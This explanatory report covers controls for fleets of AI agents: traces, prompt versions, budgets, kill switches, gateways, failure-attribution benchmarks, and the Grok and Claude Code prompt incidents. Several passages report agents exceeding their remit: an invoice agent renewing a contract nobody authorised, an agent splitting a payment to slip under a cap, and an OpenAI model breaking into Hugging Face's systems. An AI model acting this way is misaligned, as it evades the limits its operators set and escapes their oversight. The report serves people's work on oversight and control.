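# Governing fleets of AI agents: traces, prompt versions, budgets and kill switches

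## One agent, many agents and the four controls

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. These tools may query databases, make web requests, send e-mail, make payments or run code. A person gives the agent a task in ordinary language, and the model picks each step based on the results of earlier steps, so nobody writes the sequence in advance. As a result, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) note in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, the same agent given the same task twice may take different steps in a different order, and a run may last anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands.

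Some organisations now run many agents at once. A fleet is all the agents one organisation is responsible for, whether or not they are connected. An organisation can control a single agent with four tools: a trace of what it did, versioned instructions, a budget and a kill switch. It is much less clear how well these work for hundreds or thousands of agents, and the answer differs by control.

### An invoice agent and its controls

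OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, compares three ways of processing an invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and the vendor record, and asks someone if a detail looks odd. Conventional software applies fixed rules and halts when the input falls outside them. An agent reads the invoice and related correspondence, picks its tools and adapts when information is missing. In the guide's example, the agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and escalate it, and conventional software would stop. The vendor may be approved and the amount may be within the limit, but nobody gave the agent the job of signing contracts, which has legal consequences.

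The trace is the ordered record of the agent's model calls and tool calls, with the input and output of each. Here it would show the e-mail the agent opened, the purchase order it fetched, the renewal notice it came across and the payment request it sent. OpenAI also recommends that companies log who started the task, which approvals it needed and what changed in the world as a result. Order matters because early steps feed later ones. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a database read followed by an e-mail to an outsider, which together may leak data even though each is harmless alone. The finance team can use the trace to work out that the renewal notice, not a manager, set off the payment, but only afterwards, because a trace on its own doesn't prevent anything.

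A prompt version is a labelled, saved copy of the agent's standing instructions, which engineers can deploy and later restore. If someone had added a line the week before telling the agent to keep invoice processing free of interruptions, comparing the two versions would reveal it, and the team could put the old text back. Kaptein and colleagues propose a stricter form of versioning. The company computes a cryptographic hash of the agent's whole definition (a short fingerprint that changes if any character does), checks it at the start of every task, and treats each revision of the prompt as a new registration that retires the old one. Prompt instructions can make an action less likely, but they cannot guarantee obedience, because the agent may misread them or follow a contrary instruction hidden in a document.

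A budget limits what an agent may use up: money, actions, risk, or tokens, the fragments of text that providers use to measure a model's work. The invoice agent might have a ceiling on each payment and another on the number of steps per task. An agent can stay within a payment ceiling and still overspend. In *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, the research firm Forrester imagines an agent asked to pay $5,000 under a cap of $1,000 per transaction. The agent sends five transfers of $1,000, and every one passes the check. A cap would not help in the renewal case, because nothing was wrong with the amount.

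The last control is the kill switch, which lets a person stop an agent, a group of agents or a whole fleet. A circuit breaker does this automatically when a measured value passes a threshold. OpenAI separates ending an agent's task from revoking its credentials, although the word "stop" covers both. Ending the task may leave another service with a valid access pass, and revoking the credentials does not halt work already under way, so somebody has to do both. Neither step cancels the contract if the renewal has already gone through.

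### Three kinds of fleet

The simplest fleet consists of copies of one agent. A company with fifty product lines might run a copy of the invoice agent for each line, all on the same prompt version. This makes the prompt version a stronger and more dangerous control, because a single edit fixes or breaks all fifty copies.

In other fleets, the agents cooperate. One agent, the orchestrator, may divide a task and start other agents, its subagents, to work on the parts. In *trustworthy agents*, Anthropic describes the subagents in its programming product, Claude Code, as other instances of Claude that work in parallel, and concedes that users can no longer follow the work as a single thread of actions. The trace of that work therefore has branches. Agents can also cooperate through a shared workspace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration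 in which nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety research problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and posting their findings to a common forum. They used 800 cumulative hours and roughly $18,000 of computing, or about $22 per agent-hour.

Some fleets form without anyone planning them. The purchasing department has one agent, the scheduling team has another, and the customer-service software came with a third already switched on. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, calls this "agent sprawl" in *Managing AI agent sprawl across business units*. By its account, departments build the same agent twice because neither knows about the other's, and teams build their own without asking when central approval is slow. AWS sells a platform for running agents and gives no figures, so its account is better evidence of how sprawl happens than of how common it is. The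 four controls are patchiest in these fleets. There is no common prompt to restore, and Forrester points out that customers control neither the code nor the prompts of agents inside purchased software.

### How large fleets are

First-hand figures are scarce. The largest comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers, among other things, how well the company oversees its own agents. According to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. The company screens every action before the agent carries it out. It made more than a billion of these decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, which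 comes to more than 21,000 blocked actions, or nearly 700 a day.

Anthropic reported these numbers about itself. A lab that makes its own models is an unusual user of agents, so 30,000 is a poor guide to how many a bank or a manufacturer runs. But a fleet of tens of thousands does exist and does daily work. The nine agents with their forum are at the other end of the range, and one person could plausibly read everything they write to each other.

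### Registry, gateway and control plane

An organisation needs to know which agents it has before it can apply any control to the whole fleet. A registry lists them, with the owner, purpose, permissions and version of each. OpenAI's checklist for security chiefs starts with such an inventory, which it says should also include the systems and data each agent can reach. Kaptein and colleagues require every agent to be registered with an owner, a purpose and a risk class before it can start a task.

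A gateway is a checkpoint that agents' calls to models and tools must pass through, so the organisation can record, count and refuse calls there. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular says he would watch a gateway for spikes in the rate of calls, unusually large withdrawals of data and repeated denials of permission.

The control plane is the central software that combines the registry, rules, budgets and stop controls, often with a policy engine that checks each proposed action against the organisation's rules. People still use the term loosely. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, define a governance control plane as the architecture that decides, enforces and records, and give it seven functions: authority, enforcement, lineage (the chain of records from source data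 to final effect), evaluation, observability, "budget and breaker", and adaptation. They present this as their own working vocabulary and do not claim that the field has adopted it.

When an agent is missing from the registry, the company cannot centrally track its costs, trace its actions or stop it. Suppose a warehouse team builds a scheduling agent and pays for the model from the team's own account. The central office has no identity to charge the agent's tokens to, so the cost is hidden in the warehouse's budget. AWS describes the result, in which every department's bill looks manageable but the company as a whole overspends. The agent calls the model provider directly, bypassing the gateway, so there is no central trace. When the security team orders all agents to stop, the order goes only to registered agents. The warehouse can still switch its agent off if somebody there realises that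 the order applies to them.

AWS suggests a registration rate above 90% as one sign that a company is ready to hand control back to its departments. In a fleet of 1,000, that could leave nearly 100 agents that a central stop can't reach, and they are probably the least reviewed. A gateway can partly make up for this. If the payment system accepts calls only through the gateway, an unregistered agent can't pay anyone. Gaps in the registry therefore matter most for systems that still accept calls that bypass the gateway.

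### What changes when agents multiply

Even a complete registry leaves four difficulties that a single agent does not pose.

Agents can collectively exceed a limit that each one respects. Forrester gives the example of a company that allows one message per customer per day. Five agents, each in charge of a different product line, write to the same customer on the same day. Each agent has kept to its own limit, but the customer has received five messages. Combined spending also grows quickly, as *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) found in a simulation of purchasing agents.

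A shared trigger is one event, input or instruction that makes many agents act alike at the same time, such as a price alert or a malicious instruction in a document they all read. The average number of errors doesn't reflect this risk. If 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of making a certain wrong payment on a given day, the expected number of wrong payments is ten a day, whether or not the errors are independent. With independent errors, the daily count is usually close to ten and almost never passes twenty. If a single cause drives them all, there are no wrong payments on 99 days out of 100 and 1,000 on the remaining day. A finance team with the staff to reverse ten or twenty payments a day could handle the independent errors but not 1,000 at once.

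Agents also affect one another. AWS describes a case in which one department's agent writes to a shared system while another department's agent reads stale data and acts on it, and neither team knows the other's agent exists. The second agent's trace alone will show a sensible action based on wrong data, but not where that data came from. Kaptein and colleagues add that two agents can jointly break a rule, such as an information barrier inside a bank, while each stays within its own permissions.

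Finally, human attention does not grow with the fleet. Kaptein and colleagues call human approval "unscalable" if nothing selects the cases for it, since a fleet produces more requests than people can meaningfully review. At Anthropic, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a second monitoring system, which analyses the agents' work afterwards, flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 a week reach a person, or one flagged transcript in 2,000. If the fleet doubled and the number of reviewers stayed the same, it would be one in 4,000. Whether the right transcripts reach reviewers depends entirely on the software that ranks them.

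### Whether a fleet needs controls of its own

Kaptein and colleagues think these difficulties make the fleet a separate object of control, and write that governance must be "organizational, not per-agent". They argue that some violations arise from the interaction between agents, so only a system that can see several traces can detect them. Mohammadi reaches a similar conclusion about money, arguing that limits on single actions cannot keep total spending within a budget and that somebody has to keep one running balance across all the agents. Neither paper rests on a deployed system. Kaptein and colleagues offer a conceptual framework without experiments, and two of the three also list an affiliation with a company, Kyvvu. Mohammadi's main evidence is simulated.

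Brian Trzupek, a senior vice-president at the digital security company DigiCert, gives much plainer advice in IT Brew's article on the debate over kill switches after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. He recommends that companies make an inventory of all their agents, divide them into small local groups, give each agent workload an identity, and use the access controls that cloud platforms already have, revoking access where necessary. Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security argues in the same article that the familiar defences still work and only have to cope with greater speed. This approach has considerable merit, because companies already own these tools and have staff who know them, and a new central layer is one more system that can fail.

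Dividing agents into small groups can also limit a company's total loss. A company that can bear a loss of $100,000 a day can allow twenty groups $5,000 each, and the groups don't need to communicate to stay within the total. However, a group that needs $8,000 on a busy day has to stop even when other groups have allowances they aren't using. This approach also works only if someone sets a limit for each group as a whole. Permissions alone do not set that limit because, as Forrester notes, identity controls determine what an agent can access but do not affect what it does with that access.

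Both views require the inventory and the separate identities, but they differ on whether anything must keep count across agents. Ordinary business systems can do some of that counting. Forrester describes vendors that tie a payment process to the invoice number and allow only one process per number, however many agents request it. A mail system could enforce the limit of one message per customer in the same way. These rules would prevent the split payment and the five messages without any software designed for agents. They would not limit total spending if fifty agents each had good reason to pay a different invoice on the same morning. To do that, a system would have to add up the fifty payments before the money is sent.

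## Finding the agent at fault in a multi-agent trace

Finding out which agent caused a bad payment requires records from all the agents in one place, as does adding up payments across fifty agents. An engineer can read a single agent's trace from top to bottom, but when several agents are involved, the engineer has to join their traces and then find the step where the run went wrong. Finding that step is hard even when the joined trace is complete.

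### How a trace is built

A trace consists of spans, each a record of one step. A span holds a name, a start and end time, a status showing whether the step ended in an error, and details such as the model the agent called. It also holds the ID of its parent, which is the span for the step that started this one. If an agent calls a search tool, the span for the search is a child of the span for the agent's run.

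Every span in a run carries the same trace identifier. When one agent calls another over a network, the caller's software sends this identifier and the calling span's identifier with the request, and the second agent's software records both. If the second agent's software ignores them, it starts a new trace, and the run is recorded as two unconnected traces.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, sets out common names for these details in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, so that tools from different companies can read one another's records. The conventions define one span for creating an agent and another for invoking it. The invocation span can hold the agent's name, identifier and version, an identifier for the conversation, the model and the number of tokens. In a fleet of copies, the version field can link a bad step to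 a prompt version, provided the company changes the version number whenever it edits the prompt.

A trace includes the text of prompts and messages only if the company switches that on. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, gives the same warning about the library that records calls to OpenAI's models. One line of code starts the recording, but prompts and answers need a separate setting. This default is sensible because prompts often contain customer data. But a company that keeps it will see, for example, that an agent ran for four seconds and used 2,100 tokens, and won't see what anyone asked it to do.

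These names may still change. Every field specific to generative AI has the status "Development", while older general fields such as the server's address are "Stable". By May 2026 OpenTelemetry had a separate repository for the generative AI conventions, and its notice *Moved* on the old page now directs readers there. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running models and agents, found the new repository still in Development in August. It advises companies to adopt the names but track the version they use.

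### A wrong price passed through three agents

Suppose an employee asks for 600 air filters, and a purchasing workflow calls three agents in turn. The first looks up the price, the second calculates the total cost, and the third checks that cost against the department's limit. All the spans share one trace identifier.

| Span | Parent | Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Purchasing workflow | 600 air filters | order for $28,800 |
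| 2 | 1 | Price agent | air filter | price: 48 |
| 3 | 2 | Catalogue lookup | air filter | $48 per case of 12 |
| 4 | 1 | Cost agent | 600 filters, price: 48 | $28,800 |
| 5 | 1 | Budget agent | $28,800, limit $30,000 | approved |

Six hundred filters are 50 cases and should cost $2,400, but the order totals $28,800, twelve times the right amount. The price agent's own trace looks fine because the number it returned matches the catalogue. The cost agent multiplied correctly, and the budget agent was right to approve a total under its $30,000 limit. No step ended in an error. An engineer has to compare span 3 with span 4 to see that a price per case became a price per filter between one agent and the next.

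The parent links don't help much here because they show that the workflow called the cost agent, but not that the cost agent's input came from the price agent. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) treats calls and the use of information as separate relations. Its program recovers calls and replies from the format of the trace, and uses a language model to identify which steps relied on content from earlier ones. The program then follows each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects.

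One of their cases resembles the filter order. An agent fetched a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16 another agent made the mistake of leaving out *Demon Slayer* when it compared two rankings, although the table contained the film. The wrong answer appeared at step 19, when the system reported that five films were on both lists instead of six.

### The Who&When experiments

Reading traces this way takes skilled people a lot of time, so researchers have tried using language models instead. Much of their work uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 126 of the runs come from CaptainAgent, which assembles a team of agents for each task, and 58 from Magentic-One, whose agents have fixed roles. The CaptainAgent runs average 9 steps and the Magentic-One runs 29. Human annotators marked the decisive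 error in each run and the agent that made it. The decisive error is the earliest wrong step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

The benchmark compares three ways of using a language model as the judge. In "all-at-once", the model reads the whole trace and names the agent at fault and the step where the error occurred. In "step-by-step", it reads the trace one step at a time and judges at each step whether the error has occurred. In "binary search", it judges which half of the trace contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains.

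*AgenTracer*, which introduced a small model trained for this task, reports that the best reasoning models of 2025 were generally less than 10% accurate. Deng and colleagues later repeated the three methods with a newer model, GLM-5.2. All-at-once named the right agent in 62.5% of runs and the right step in 17.9%. The corresponding figures were 46.7% and 27.2% for step-by-step, and 54.9% and 31.5% for binary search.

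Judges score higher on naming the agent at fault than on naming the step, partly because a run has far fewer agents than steps. A judge that picks the wrong step can also still name the right agent. An engineer who knows only the agent may have a lot left to read, especially if that agent acted ten times in the run.

### The best results since, and whether they compare

Across all 184 runs, Deng and colleagues' own method correctly identified the agent at fault in 72.3% and the step in 52.7%. Its advantage shrinks if an engineer only needs an answer within three steps of the error. With GLM-5.2, their method came that close in 71.7% of runs, compared with 68.5% for plain all-at-once. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all-at-once was ahead, at 72.8% against 69.0%. A company that only wants to know roughly where to start reading may not need a method more elaborate than all-at-once.

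*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the newest commercial models on this task without a special method. The best score for identifying the faulty step was 52.4% on the short runs, from GPT-5.6 Terra, and 39.3% on the long ones, from Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of the long runs. These percentages are consistent with a test on 63 short and 28 long runs rather than the full benchmark, in which case each long run would count for 3.6 points.

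Finding the agent at fault also depends on what the judge can see. Who&When records the agents' outputs but not their inputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the cause can't be reliably found from such records in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. The paper introduces another benchmark, TraceElephant, with 220 failed runs that include every input, the agents' configuration and an environment for rerunning the system. With complete traces, the paper's main method named the right agent in 65.9% of runs and the right step in 30.3%. Step accuracy fell to 19% without the inputs, and to 17% without both the inputs and the configuration data. With complete traces, rerunning the system from a suspected step to test the suspicion raised step accuracy only to 33.3%.

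Chen and colleagues' method scored 11 points lower without the inputs, which are among the data that OpenTelemetry records only if a company turns this on.

The highest scores are on *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor with 12,326 failed runs. Its builders injected an error into successful runs at a chosen step and, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, kept only the runs that then failed, so they knew the cause of every failure. Deng and colleagues scored 80.3% for identifying the faulty step on 300 text runs from this set.

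| Test set | Failed runs | Origin of failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Deng and colleagues | 184 | natural | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant with reruns, Chen and colleagues | 220 | natural | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro sample, Deng and colleagues | 300 (89 for the agent score) | injected | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The rows are not comparable. With the same model, the all-at-once method finds the right step in 17.9% of the original runs and 69.7% of the Pro sample, so most of the jump from 52.7% to 80.3% is probably due to an easier test.

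*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found one reason why it may be easier. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-based classifier that looks at the agent's reasoning one step at a time and never compares steps. It picked out the faulty step in 95% and 100% of runs in the two Who&When Pro systems that record reasoning. In the system where the classifier scored 100%, GPT-4.1 scored 58.8% when reading whole runs. The injected errors evidently change the wording in ways the classifier can detect. In that system, the recorded reasoning also stops right after the error in 310 of 311 runs, and models trained on those runs learned to depend on this. They scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added some reasoning after the error. Untrained judges lost at most 9 points. Deng and colleagues' method involves no such training, so the missing reasoning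 probably doesn't explain their score.

The method that finds more injected errors can find fewer natural failures. On AFTraj, a test set with both, a similar word classifier found 65.7% of the injected errors and GPT-4.1 found 48.1%. On the natural failures, the classifier found 20.0% and GPT-4.1 found 54.5%.

The benchmarks also define blame differently. Under the rule in Who&When, the price agent is plausibly responsible for the filter order because it dropped the words "per case". TraceElephant places the decisive step where the system misses its last chance to recover. Under that rule, the budget agent would be at fault if its job included checking prices against the catalogue. Neither definition seems wrong to me, but they would lead an engineer to examine different prompts.

 

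Human experts also disagree, more about which step caused a failure than about which agent did. Chen and colleagues' annotators, working independently, reached an agreement score of 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore combines several views of which steps caused a failure. Traces also differ in length and in where the decisive error occurs. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) notes that decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early. In the 486 hand-labelled failures of *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which include programming runs averaging 120 steps, they often come in the middle or later.

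On natural failures, the best methods of 2026 identify the right step between a third and just over half of the time. This is accurate enough to suggest where an engineer should look first, but a person should check the diagnosis before a company retires an agent or rewrites a prompt.

### What grows with the fleet

The storage needed for traces grows with the number of agents, and faster with the length of their runs. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens and the model rereads everything so far at every step. A trace that records complete inputs then holds 1,000 tokens for the first step, 2,000 for the second, and so on. That adds up to 55,000 tokens for a 10-step run and about 5 million, or roughly 20 megabytes, for a 100-step run. A thousand 100-step runs a day produce 20 gigabytes, which most companies can afford to keep. Storing only the new text at each step would cut that by a factor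 of about 50. Reading the traces is harder than storing them, as the investigators of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident found with the traces of about 1,200 agents.

Companies that want to store less can keep a sample, but a random sample tends to miss the rare runs that matter most. If 20 runs a day go wrong in the same way, a 1% sample will contain none of them on about 82% of days. Sampling each agent's records separately is worse, because parts of the same run get lost. If three agents' systems each independently keep a random 10% of their records, only one run in a thousand will keep all three parts. The systems can avoid this by using the shared trace identifier to choose which runs to keep, so that they all keep the same 10%.

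A company can also wait until each run ends and keep only those that went wrong, but its software then has to recognise them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, unlike a conventional program that halts with an error message. A rule that keeps only runs with errors would discard the filter order, because every step in it succeeded. Keeping every run that spends money or changes an outside record would be safer.

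Links between vendors' systems break when the vendors use different names for the same detail or when the trace identifier is missing. Names can differ even if both vendors follow OpenTelemetry's rules, under which existing tools built on version 1.36 or earlier of its conventions should not switch to newer names by default. This rule protects customers' dashboards, and software can translate the names afterwards. A missing trace identifier is worse, because engineers then have to match the two halves of a run by order number or time of day, if the records contain them.

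One agent can affect another without leaving any link between their traces. Suppose the price agent saves "48" in a shared price list, and ten other agents read the list the following week. Each of those runs starts from its own request, so its trace has no parent link back to the price agent. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) examined 22 tools for managing agents and found none that fully covered the effects of agents acting on one another. It scored the tools against its own criteria, so the exact result depends on those criteria, but the price list illustrates the gap. A company can narrow it by saving the writer's trace identifier next to each entry, so that an engineer who finds a bad price can go straight to the run that wrote it. This works only where the company controls the database and every agent writes through software that adds the identifier.

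### Before an action and after it

IBM's *The CIO’s playbook for managing multi-agent AI systems* objects that being able to see a problem doesn't give operators control over it. In its example, a workflow is stuck in an endless loop. The dashboard shows the loop, but operators can only stop it by shutting down the whole process, which may also be running dozens or hundreds of healthy workflows. The argument is sound, though IBM has an interest in making it because it sells software for stopping workflows individually.

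A gateway can still use a trace to check an action before it happens. When a payment request arrives with its trace identifier, the gateway can look up the earlier steps in the run, count them, add up their tokens and see whether they include an approval. A rule requiring a unit with every price would have caught the filter order before it went out. Such checks catch only faults that somebody anticipated. They also need a current record, but tracing software usually sends a span to storage only when the step has ended, so the gateway has to inspect the pending request itself.

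A language model could watch the trace as it grows and raise an alarm about faults that no rule covers. AFTraj tests roughly this: the judge sees one turn at a time and has to name the first faulty one. Xu and Gao report that GPT-4.1 was right in 50.3% of 163 failed runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 60.7%. Since all 163 runs had failed, these scores don't measure how often a judge would stop a healthy run. In a fleet with 10,000 healthy runs a day, a judge that wrongly stopped 1% of them would interrupt 100. Even a correct alarm comes after the faulty turn, too late to prevent a payment made in that turn.

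Most failure attribution starts later still, after somebody knows that the run failed. In Chen and colleagues' main tests, the judge also knew the correct answer to the task. When the judge didn't have the answer, its accuracy fell from 65.9% to 59.1% at identifying the agent at fault and from 30.3% to 26.1% at identifying the step. A company investigating a strange order often won't have the correct answer, at least at first.

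The diagnosis can improve the next run. Deng and colleagues passed their method's findings to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into written guidance for agents, and accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill alone. In the filter example, the company could use the joined trace to correct the price agent's instructions and search for every other order that used a price of 48, but recovering the $26,400 would depend on the supplier.

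## Prompt changes that reached every copy of Grok and Claude Code

An edit to the price agent's instructions reaches every copy, whether it fixes a mistake or introduces one, even if the copies never communicate. Telukunta and colleagues describe a similar risk in shared models, which can make seemingly independent agents fail together. But a company usually changes its model only a few times a year, and anyone with the right access can change a prompt in a minute.

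### Grok, May and July 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. When users of the social network X tag it in a post, it replies publicly. It mostly answers questions rather than carrying out long tasks, but all its replies on X depend on one system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), so a change to that prompt can affect every reply that follows.

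At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that it had bypassed the company's prompt review process. xAI did not say who made the change, how they avoided the review or when the company reversed it. Platformer reported that the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

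xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, so that the public could inspect every change. It also promised extra checks on employees' edits and a monitoring team on duty around the clock. There was some reason to expect publication to help. In February, users on X had spotted an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), an xAI co-founder explained that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation.

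The new measures did not prevent a worse failure in July. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an xAI update to code upstream of the bot added a set of discarded instructions to Grok's prompt. Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said this lasted 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), so the company disabled the bot at around 3 p.m. the next day. Staff had noticed the replies that morning, so Grok probably kept posting for at least three hours afterwards.

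xAI's engineers looked for the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes. They blamed three instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the last told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. The instruction about tone was especially harmful because it led Grok to go along with hateful posts earlier in a thread. None of these lines mentions Hitler or Jews, and a reviewer could easily have approved them. The fault would have been much easier to see in a test on real threads.

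Publishing the prompts did not reveal the problem because the published text differed from the text Grok was using. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness was missing from the published history, and that xAI updated its public collection by hand. The line came in through a code change, so a review of the prompt file would probably have missed it too. A company therefore needs to record the full text the model receives after all the software has added its parts. A hash of that text, like the one Kaptein and colleagues propose for an agent's definition, would have changed when the line entered the prompt at 11 p.m.

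A company can restore an old version of a prompt before it knows which line caused the problem. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI removed one directive on Tuesday 8 July. The full diagnosis appeared late that Friday.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

From early March 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes, only one of them to the system prompt.

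| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Duration | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

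Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt because its new model, Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. While investigating complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic took the line out. The line was added after March, so it can't explain complaints made that month.

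A drop of this size is easy to miss. If the old version completes 80% of tasks and the new one 77%, a team needs about 2,900 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It can use fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

Restoring an earlier prompt would not have fixed the other two problems. Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately, because long pauses made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower quality, which it judged acceptable, but users disagreed. The bug came from an attempt to save money by clearing old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn. Human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product all missed the bug. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm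 the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce.

Each change affected a different group of users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic couldn't distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback.

Anthropic itself divided the blame this way, but users suspected another cause. InfoQ (2026) reports complaints that Claude Code hands work to subagents running on Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expect. Users can see this only in detailed logs, and Anthropic's account does not discuss it.

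Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It has also promised gradual releases for any change that might reduce quality, and wants more of its staff to use the public build.

### Releasing a version in stages

Before testing a new prompt, a company must know exactly which version each agent is using. Nowicki's *Managed Agents tutorial* (2026) shows how this works on Anthropic's platform, using an agent that sends customers' support tickets to one of four teams. Every edit creates a numbered version that nobody can alter. The program that starts the agent can "pin" a version by requesting it by number.

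The next step is to test the new version against the old one on the same tasks. In the example, version 1 sent 19 of 20 test tickets to the right team. Version 2 added a rule that any ticket mentioning API usage or rate limits should go to the platform team. But the company charges by usage, so billing questions often mention usage too. Version 2 sent only two of the five billing tickets to the right team, compared with four for version 1, while the other teams' scores stayed the same. The company only had to pin version 1 again to restore it.

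Two extra errors are weak evidence that version 2 is worse at billing tickets. If the two versions were equally good, version 2 would still do at least this much worse by chance about a quarter of the time. The regression is believable mainly because the new rule explains it. A team without such an explanation should test more billing tickets before drawing a conclusion.

Someone then has to approve the release, but the platform has no built-in approval step. Anyone with a key to the workspace can create a version, and programs that haven't pinned a version will use the new one in their next session. Nowicki advises companies to pin a version for all live work and to require review before anyone changes the pin. This would prevent a lone edit like the one to Grok in May, as long as the person editing the prompt can't also change the pin.

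After approval, the new version should go to a small share of the agents. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls this share the canary and the rest the control. In its example, a faulty version fails on 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall failure rate rises by one percentage point. The small share protects customers but makes the fault hard to see in the overall rate, so the company has to count failures separately for each version.

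Google warns against comparing the whole system before and after a change, because usage differs between, for example, weekdays and weekends. Running the canary and the control at the same time is safer. Google also strongly advises running only one canary test at a time. At Anthropic, the lower reasoning effort and the deletion bug overlapped for 12 days.

If the canary does as well as the control, the company gives it a larger share and compares again. Otherwise it restores the old version. Google suggests checking for obvious problems such as crashes in the small first stage, and using larger stages for measures that need more data. For purchasing agents, those measures should include the share of orders that employees later correct, because a wrong order often produces no error message.

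### A fault in one task per thousand

Suppose a new prompt causes a fault in one of every 1,000 tasks. The chance of seeing at least one fault in a trial of 1,000 tasks is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. More than a third of such trials would show no faults, and the company might release the prompt to the whole fleet. At 100,000 tasks a day, the prompt would cause about 100 faults a day.

With 3,000 trial tasks, the chance of seeing the fault rises to 95%. A canary running 5% of the fleet's work would process 5,000 tasks on its first day and produce about five failures, with a 99% chance of at least one. In this respect, a large fleet is easier to control than a small one. A company with only 100 tasks a day would need ten days to run 1,000, even if it used the new prompt for all of them.

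The company still has to recognise the failure. A single payment to the wrong supplier may be unusual enough to reveal the fault. But suppose 1% of tasks already fail for other reasons and the new failures look the same. The canary would then have about 55 failures a day instead of 50, and the daily count typically varies by about seven through chance alone. The company would have to compare the canary with the control for about two and a half weeks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies would wait that long, so some faults of this kind will reach the whole fleet even when everyone follows the method.

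### Restoring more than the prompt

Test results from one model are weak evidence of how a prompt will work with another. Anthropic wrote the prompt's length limit for Opus 4.7 but also sent it to older models, where it lowered quality. The company now tells its engineers to restrict such instructions to the model they are meant for.

Software around the model can go out of date in the same way. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle, so engineers made the surrounding software clear the conversation at intervals. Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the workaround became useless. A company that removed the workaround and later went back to Sonnet 4.5 would have to restore it to keep the model from finishing tasks early again.

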